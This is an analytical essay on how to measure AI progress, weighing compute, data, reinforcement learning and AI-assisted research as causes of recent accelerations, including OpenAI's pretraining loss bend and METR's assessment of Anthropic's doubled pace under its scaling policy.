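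Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They didn't use loss because it depends partly on how closely the test text resembles the training text, which would have made comparisons between datasets unfair. At 10^19 operations, better data had raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold since 2019, and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, and the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

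If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, and data account for two-thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Every comparison holds training compute fixed, so growth in compute can't have inflated this result.

Other inputs could still have contributed. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on the forum Reddit. Later datasets drew on much larger collections of web pages, and their makers trained additional models to select the most useful text. This takes labour and computing power that a final training run doesn't include. Leading AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI. Compute efficiency may therefore improve because companies spend more on data, even if each dollar spent on data achieves no more than before.

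### When more compute looks like a better method

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that is worth 1.1 times as much compute at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. Suppose a laboratory adopts this method in January for a small model and uses it again in December for a much larger one:

| Model | Training compute | Compute the old method would need | Measured efficiency gain |
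|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.1 times |
| December | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 times |

The laboratory has discovered nothing since January, but its measured efficiency has risen 3.6-fold because its compute increased. An analyst who assumes that efficiency doesn't depend on scale would wrongly attribute the rise to better methods.

Steady growth in compute produces the same confusion more gradually. Suppose the method's value rises as a power of compute between those two points. Measured efficiency then grows by 20% a year when compute grows fivefold a year, by 43% when compute grows 25-fold, and not at all when compute is constant. A bend in spending therefore bends both the compute trend and the measured efficiency trend.

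Davidson accepts that this distortion exists but argues it is probably small in AI companies' own figures. He describes a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should run the 2026 methods on the original 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the real gain is 2.5.

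Frequent measurement shrinks the difference because each new method soon becomes part of the baseline, and growth in its value then no longer counts as progress. For the method in the table, with compute growing fivefold a year, annual comparisons would overstate its value by up to 20% and quarterly ones by up to 5%. Davidson guesses that companies re-measure every few months. His argument doesn't apply to estimates that compare today's models with a baseline from 2012 or 2017.

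Re-measuring also does not remove every effect of compute on progress. Forethought's notes point out that a method that helps only a little at small scale is hard to discover at that scale. Researchers could easily mistake a 1.1-fold gain for noise, whereas a fourfold gain is obvious. More compute may therefore speed up the discovery of methods, and re-measuring would still count those discoveries as technical progress.

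Settling the dispute would require data that only AI companies have. The companies would need to train small models with each generation of methods at several levels of compute, including the level the previous generation used, and publish the results with the dates. Comparing generations at equal compute would show how much of the reported gain depends on scale. To find out whether growing compute also helps researchers discover methods, analysts would need to compare periods when the largest experiments grew quickly with periods when they did not.

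In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman argue for publishing such data. OpenAI took a step in this direction by releasing loss figures for its own models in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, these losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. But loss by date alone can't show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from more compute.

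### From small runs to large ones

Leading models use more than a million times as much compute as the largest runs in either experiment, and the value of an innovation can change greatly across that range. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering data shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, the 12-fold gain from data overstates the gain for the largest models.

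Small runs can also make an innovation look less valuable than it is. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, based on earlier research. Forethought cites two other studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain grew with compute. Patel and Han also argue that model research has mainly made large training runs possible, for example by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small run rarely has these problems, so an innovation that solves them saves it almost no compute.

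The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but a full search over settings at every size would have been too expensive.

Both experiments cover pre-training only. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it also raised running costs. This training rewards a model for correct answers, so it works only if the model already gets some right. A very small model may almost never do so, and an experiment at that size could miss the benefit entirely.

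## Recent accelerations in AI capability: inputs or returns

Training models to reason is also the leading explanation for an acceleration in AI capability that began in 2024. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. Researchers disagree about how much of each acceleration came from larger inputs and how much from better returns on them.

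### Reasoning models and the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the first acceleration in four measures. Two are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for software tasks. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

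In a hindcasting test, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the models released up to a given date, scored each curve's forecasts for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best.

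According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 is about 3.5 months instead of seven. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, and twice the old slope on a logarithmic scale. METR suspected this change in its original study but had only six data points to support it.

The new doubling time doesn't depend much on how METR timed the people it compared with AI. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task difficulty would affect it. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to faster workers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and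 the measured trend would understate progress.

The input explanation is that companies started from a low base and very quickly scaled up a new input, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes reinforcement learning compute as catching up with pre-training compute, and as having almost caught up by the time of xAI's Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5. If the extra growth then stopped, the long-term trend would have shifted forward by less than a year and would continue at its old slope.

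Whether the old slope returns depends on how fast reinforcement learning compute was growing before it began to catch up with pre-training compute. Suppose a capability score rises one point for every tenfold increase in pre-training compute and another point for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Pre-training compute grows fourfold a year throughout. Reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute, stays constant at first, then grows tenfold every four months until it equals pre-training compute.

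| Phase | Growth of pre-training compute per year | Growth of reinforcement learning compute per year | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 times | None | 0.6 |
| Catch-up, about ten months | 4 times | 1,000 times | 3.6 |
| Afterwards | 4 times | 4 times | 1.2 |

The score jumps and then rises at twice its old slope, even though the return on each input never changes. If reinforcement learning compute had already been growing fourfold a year while it was still low, the slope would have been 1.2 both before and after the catch-up, and the score would have jumped without a change in slope.

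The faster slope has lasted longer than would be expected from a brief catch-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the best ECI score at each date rose about twice as fast after mid-to-late 2024 as before, with a roughly constant slope in each period. This pattern fits the table better than it fits a pure one-time effect. It would also fit a lasting improvement in methods, since reasoning models differ from their predecessors in more than compute. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months.

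A sceptic can also doubt the bend itself. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a at 1 and b at 0, raising ability from 0 to 1 to 2 takes the chance from 50% to 73% to 88%. The statistical model defines those two steps as equal, but nothing guarantees that they are equally hard to make. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people also design benchmarks around what current models can do, so the 2024 acceleration in both ECI and time horizons could be a shared artefact of measurement.

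WeirdML V2 partly answers the objection that the scale itself produces the bend. Epoch AI scored it with almost the same statistical model and found no bend, so the scale alone doesn't produce one, though the choice of tasks still might. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setup companies have not trained them for. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real bend. The evidence for a faster trend is strong for checkable tasks but much weaker for other kinds of work.

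### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models, which have been through pre-training only. He wanted AI companies to use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. The measurements use a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training.

To calculate a model's loss, an analyst takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a sample, then averages the results (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

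Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the 13 models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times.

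Faster growth in effective compute could produce such a bend, but how much faster depends on the growth rate before it. Under a pure power law with no irreducible loss,

annual percentage fall in loss ≈ α × ln(g)

where α is the exponent of the scaling law and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If α is constant, a slope seven times as steep requires ln(g) to be seven times as large, so the new growth factor is the old one raised to the seventh power.

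| Growth of effective compute before 2026 | Growth needed for a slope 4 times as steep | 7 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 5 times | 17 times | 58 times |
| 2 times a year | 16 times | 128 times | 1,024 times |
| 4 times a year | 256 times | About 16,000 times | About 1 million times |

Growth of 17 times a year is fast but more believable than growth of 16,000 times, which is not believable, since fivefold growth in training compute and a 3.4-fold gain in efficiency would together produce the 17. The table slightly understates the required growth, because the same fall in points is a larger percentage of a lower loss. If part of the loss is irreducible, the required growth would be higher still.

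The exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, 0.093, gives a rough idea of which row applies. With no irreducible loss, it implies that OpenAI's effective compute for pre-training grew about 1.3-fold a year before the bend and 8-fold a year after it. If 0.4 of the loss is irreducible, the figures are about 1.6 and 66. The exponent was measured on different text from one company's code, so only the contrast between the two periods deserves much weight. Under either assumption, growth before the bend would have been unusually slow for a leading AI company.

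Other evidence supports this. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and began to improve with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had already achieved part of the 2026 improvement by making a model bigger.

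The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) bases a full explanation on this delay in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed pre-training, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power it had acquired in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

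Averaging over the delay removes most of the apparent acceleration. Loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, which is about 0.04 a year over roughly 3.7 years. A company that had improved at that pace throughout would have reached the same loss without a bend. Delay is therefore a good explanation of the steep segment, but it doesn't show how much of the accumulated progress came from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

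The explanations lead to different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a fall of 0.156 a year would reach the middle of that range in about five months, while a fall of 0.04 a year would take until well into 2028. If delay caused the bend, the fast decline should end when OpenAI has used up its backlog. If a new method has made the scaling line steeper, as the transformer did, the fast decline could continue as long as compute keeps growing.

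Some of the bend may come from the measurements. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer, each would be about 5% harder to predict, and a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 with no change in the model. That increase would hide progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the bend, but it couldn't cause the later fall in loss unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would be like plotting a price against cumulative production instead of time.

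### Loss and capability bend at different times

Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index bends in early 2026, which is odd if loss measures something close to intelligence. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers, in a research note of 5 December, suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes, and the gains in OpenAI's models have come from lower loss and better token use in different proportions over time. METR offers this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

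Anthropic's experience supports the idea that the two sources are separate. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll quotes his observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability, including on ECI, with almost no change in loss. Loss therefore can't be used to detect the input that probably caused the 2024 acceleration.

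On this account, changes in compute growth explain both of OpenAI's bends. Post-training compute grew rapidly in 2024 and 2025 while pre-training compute barely grew, so capability improved faster but loss did not fall faster. When pre-training compute began growing again, loss fell quickly. Capability could have stayed on its existing trend if growth in reinforcement learning compute was slowing at the same time, which is plausible once reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute. OpenAI has not published the compute figures that would confirm this.

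Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A similar burst of new methods at both companies would produce a smaller bend in Anthropic's trend, which was already steeper. The two companies use different data, so their loss levels can't be compared directly.

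### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence on a single company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

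The main published measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

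When METR included models from all developers, the factor dropped to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. The same low-baseline problem affects OpenAI's loss.

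A one-time increase in model size could account for part of the rise that METR's line treats as continuous acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change in pace. Scores for unreleased models rule that out, because they continue to rise faster than the old line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

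Readers cannot check the stronger evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and mark where they relied on redacted material, but it says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher's preferred explanation is redacted in the published text and identified only as a non-AI factor.

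### How much of it is AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, by helping people do research. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first bent. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

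If AI alone were doubling progress, it would have to speed up researchers far more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress is growth in effective compute, and part of that comes from training compute, whose growth had not sped up. If training compute normally supplies between a third and a half of the growth, efficiency must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times.

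Efficiency in turn depends on both researchers and experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experimental compute equal weight,

pace of efficiency gains = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

and with experimental compute on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra thinks the figure may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees put their own speedup at about 12 times in informal polls. That looks like a close match, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a person can finish tasks twelve times as fast without the company's experiments finishing any sooner.

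Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that experimental compute stayed on its old path. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves R&D compute as a candidate. If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy or reassign chips to run the tests. Tadepalli uses a production function from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

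software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by K, and an extra unit of compute always costs the same, a company gets the most for its money by also multiplying its R&D compute by K. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

| Change | Labour | R&D compute | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help only | 2 times | No change | 1.46 times |
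| More compute only | No change | 2 times | 1.37 times |
| Both | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Much more AI help, same compute | 3.5 times | No change | 2 times |

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the doubling in the third row and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) gives the resulting shares as 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% unexplained.

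Interviews with Anthropic's researchers lend the argument some support. One researcher, previously held up by writing code, described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". But Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from what a sensible company would do, rather than from records of what Anthropic did. That growth would also have to have sped up to explain a bend, since rapid growth at an unchanged rate would be part of the old trend.

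AI's share of the acceleration would be larger if extra compute were expensive. Anthropic can get more R&D compute only by buying it in a tight market or by taking it from training runs and paying customers. In Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80% if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the company doubles the amount it uses. AI's share would also be larger if Anthropic were slow to increase its R&D compute, but a year after the acceleration began, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal increase, measured in logarithms. Tadepalli considers that unlikely because Anthropic's managers think constantly about how to allocate their chips. Giving labour a weight of 0.9 would also restore METR's figure, but staff cost less than R&D compute, which suggests a much lower weight.

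The two estimates partly answer different questions. If AI had never helped, Anthropic would have had less reason to add R&D compute, so AI could be the original cause of both contributions. If a regulator froze R&D compute but let AI assistance double labour, progress would speed up only 1.46-fold. Tadepalli concludes that limits on R&D compute would slow AI-driven research more than METR's attribution suggests.

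Cotra's estimate also depends on whether R&D compute rises in step with labour. If it does, a two- to threefold improvement in efficiency growth requires only two to three times as much labour, rather than four to nine times, so the same acceleration would be evidence of much weaker AI assistance.

Higher returns to research effort are a third possible explanation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that anyone who doubts AI's contribution should raise their estimate of how much progress a given amount of research effort brings, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up. He takes METR's account of late 2025 as a sign that AI progress became somewhat easier for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Hiring could weaken that inference. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, and two of the eleven researchers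 METR quotes named hiring as one of the biggest factors.

### Did each company speed up once?

nostalgebraist proposes an explanation that links Anthropic's bend to the one in 2024. The 2024 acceleration at the industry's frontier was really an acceleration by OpenAI, whose models pulled ahead of the rest. Anthropic's models show no such change that year. Their pace in ordinary ECI, which anyone can check, roughly doubled in late 2025 and then stayed steady. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either bend, so after its own it overtook OpenAI and became the frontier.

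If AI assistance had doubled the rate of progress on top of the earlier acceleration, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it is moving about twice as fast. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's bend shouldn't be the same speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's bend to coding agents, because agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it.

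This explanation fits the timing, and METR agrees that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding on training compute. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each domain, so METR should have noticed a surge like OpenAI's. A surge from a very low base could still be easy to miss in a total, and the published assessment doesn't include the breakdown. METR's account also has a difficulty. If a non-AI factor started the acceleration and AI now sustains most of it, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other factor's faded, or the line after the bend would not look straight.

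Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speedup overall, and that the company credited one Gemini model's above-trend score to greater inputs, namely more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, so heavy use of AI does not by itself double a laboratory's pace.

### A policy that depends on the cause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes two conditions for meeting this threshold in the version of the policy in force since July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating that research rather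 than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

The first condition is close to its threshold. METR's central estimate for AECI is 1.9, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 for another indicator from Anthropic's private risk report. The public version from August gives the speedup as less than 2. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, so if the months before October 2025 were unusually slow, the right baseline is higher than METR's and the ratio is lower.

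Tadepalli's argument bears on the second. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.74-fold. If AI accounts for 44%, the increase would be 1.36-fold. The word "plausibly" makes the threshold easier to meet, so Anthropic could reasonably treat either figure as enough for caution. But readers who agree on how fast the models are improving could still disagree about whether the company has crossed its threshold.

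More data on R&D compute would narrow that disagreement but not end it, because AI labour itself runs on compute. According to dprkay's reading of a chart published by OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use consumed about $7,500 worth of tokens a day in mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Over 250 working days, that comes to $1.9 million. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of the list price, the total would be about as much as a good salary.

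In the limiting case where AI does all the research labour,

labour = compute used to run AI researchers × work done per unit of that compute

Putting this into Tadepalli's production function gives

software progress = (R × q)^0.55 × E^0.45

where R is the compute that runs AI researchers, E is the compute for their experiments and q is the work that each unit of R gets done. If a company doubles R and E, progress doubles. One accountant would credit 55% of this to AI labour and 45% to compute, and another would credit all of it to compute, since the company has bought nothing but chips.

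A better model raises q instead. Doubling q increases the pace 1.46-fold with no extra hardware, so an analyst who counts only compute would record higher technical returns. Yet q is higher because of earlier research, and much of that research also depended on compute. The chip industry had a similar loop, in which progress raised revenue and revenue paid for researchers, but in AI the product also does some of the research.

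Anthropic's policy treats automation by AI and faster growth in compute as alternatives. A company that ran the same AI researchers on twice as many chips and doubled its experiments would have both at the same time.
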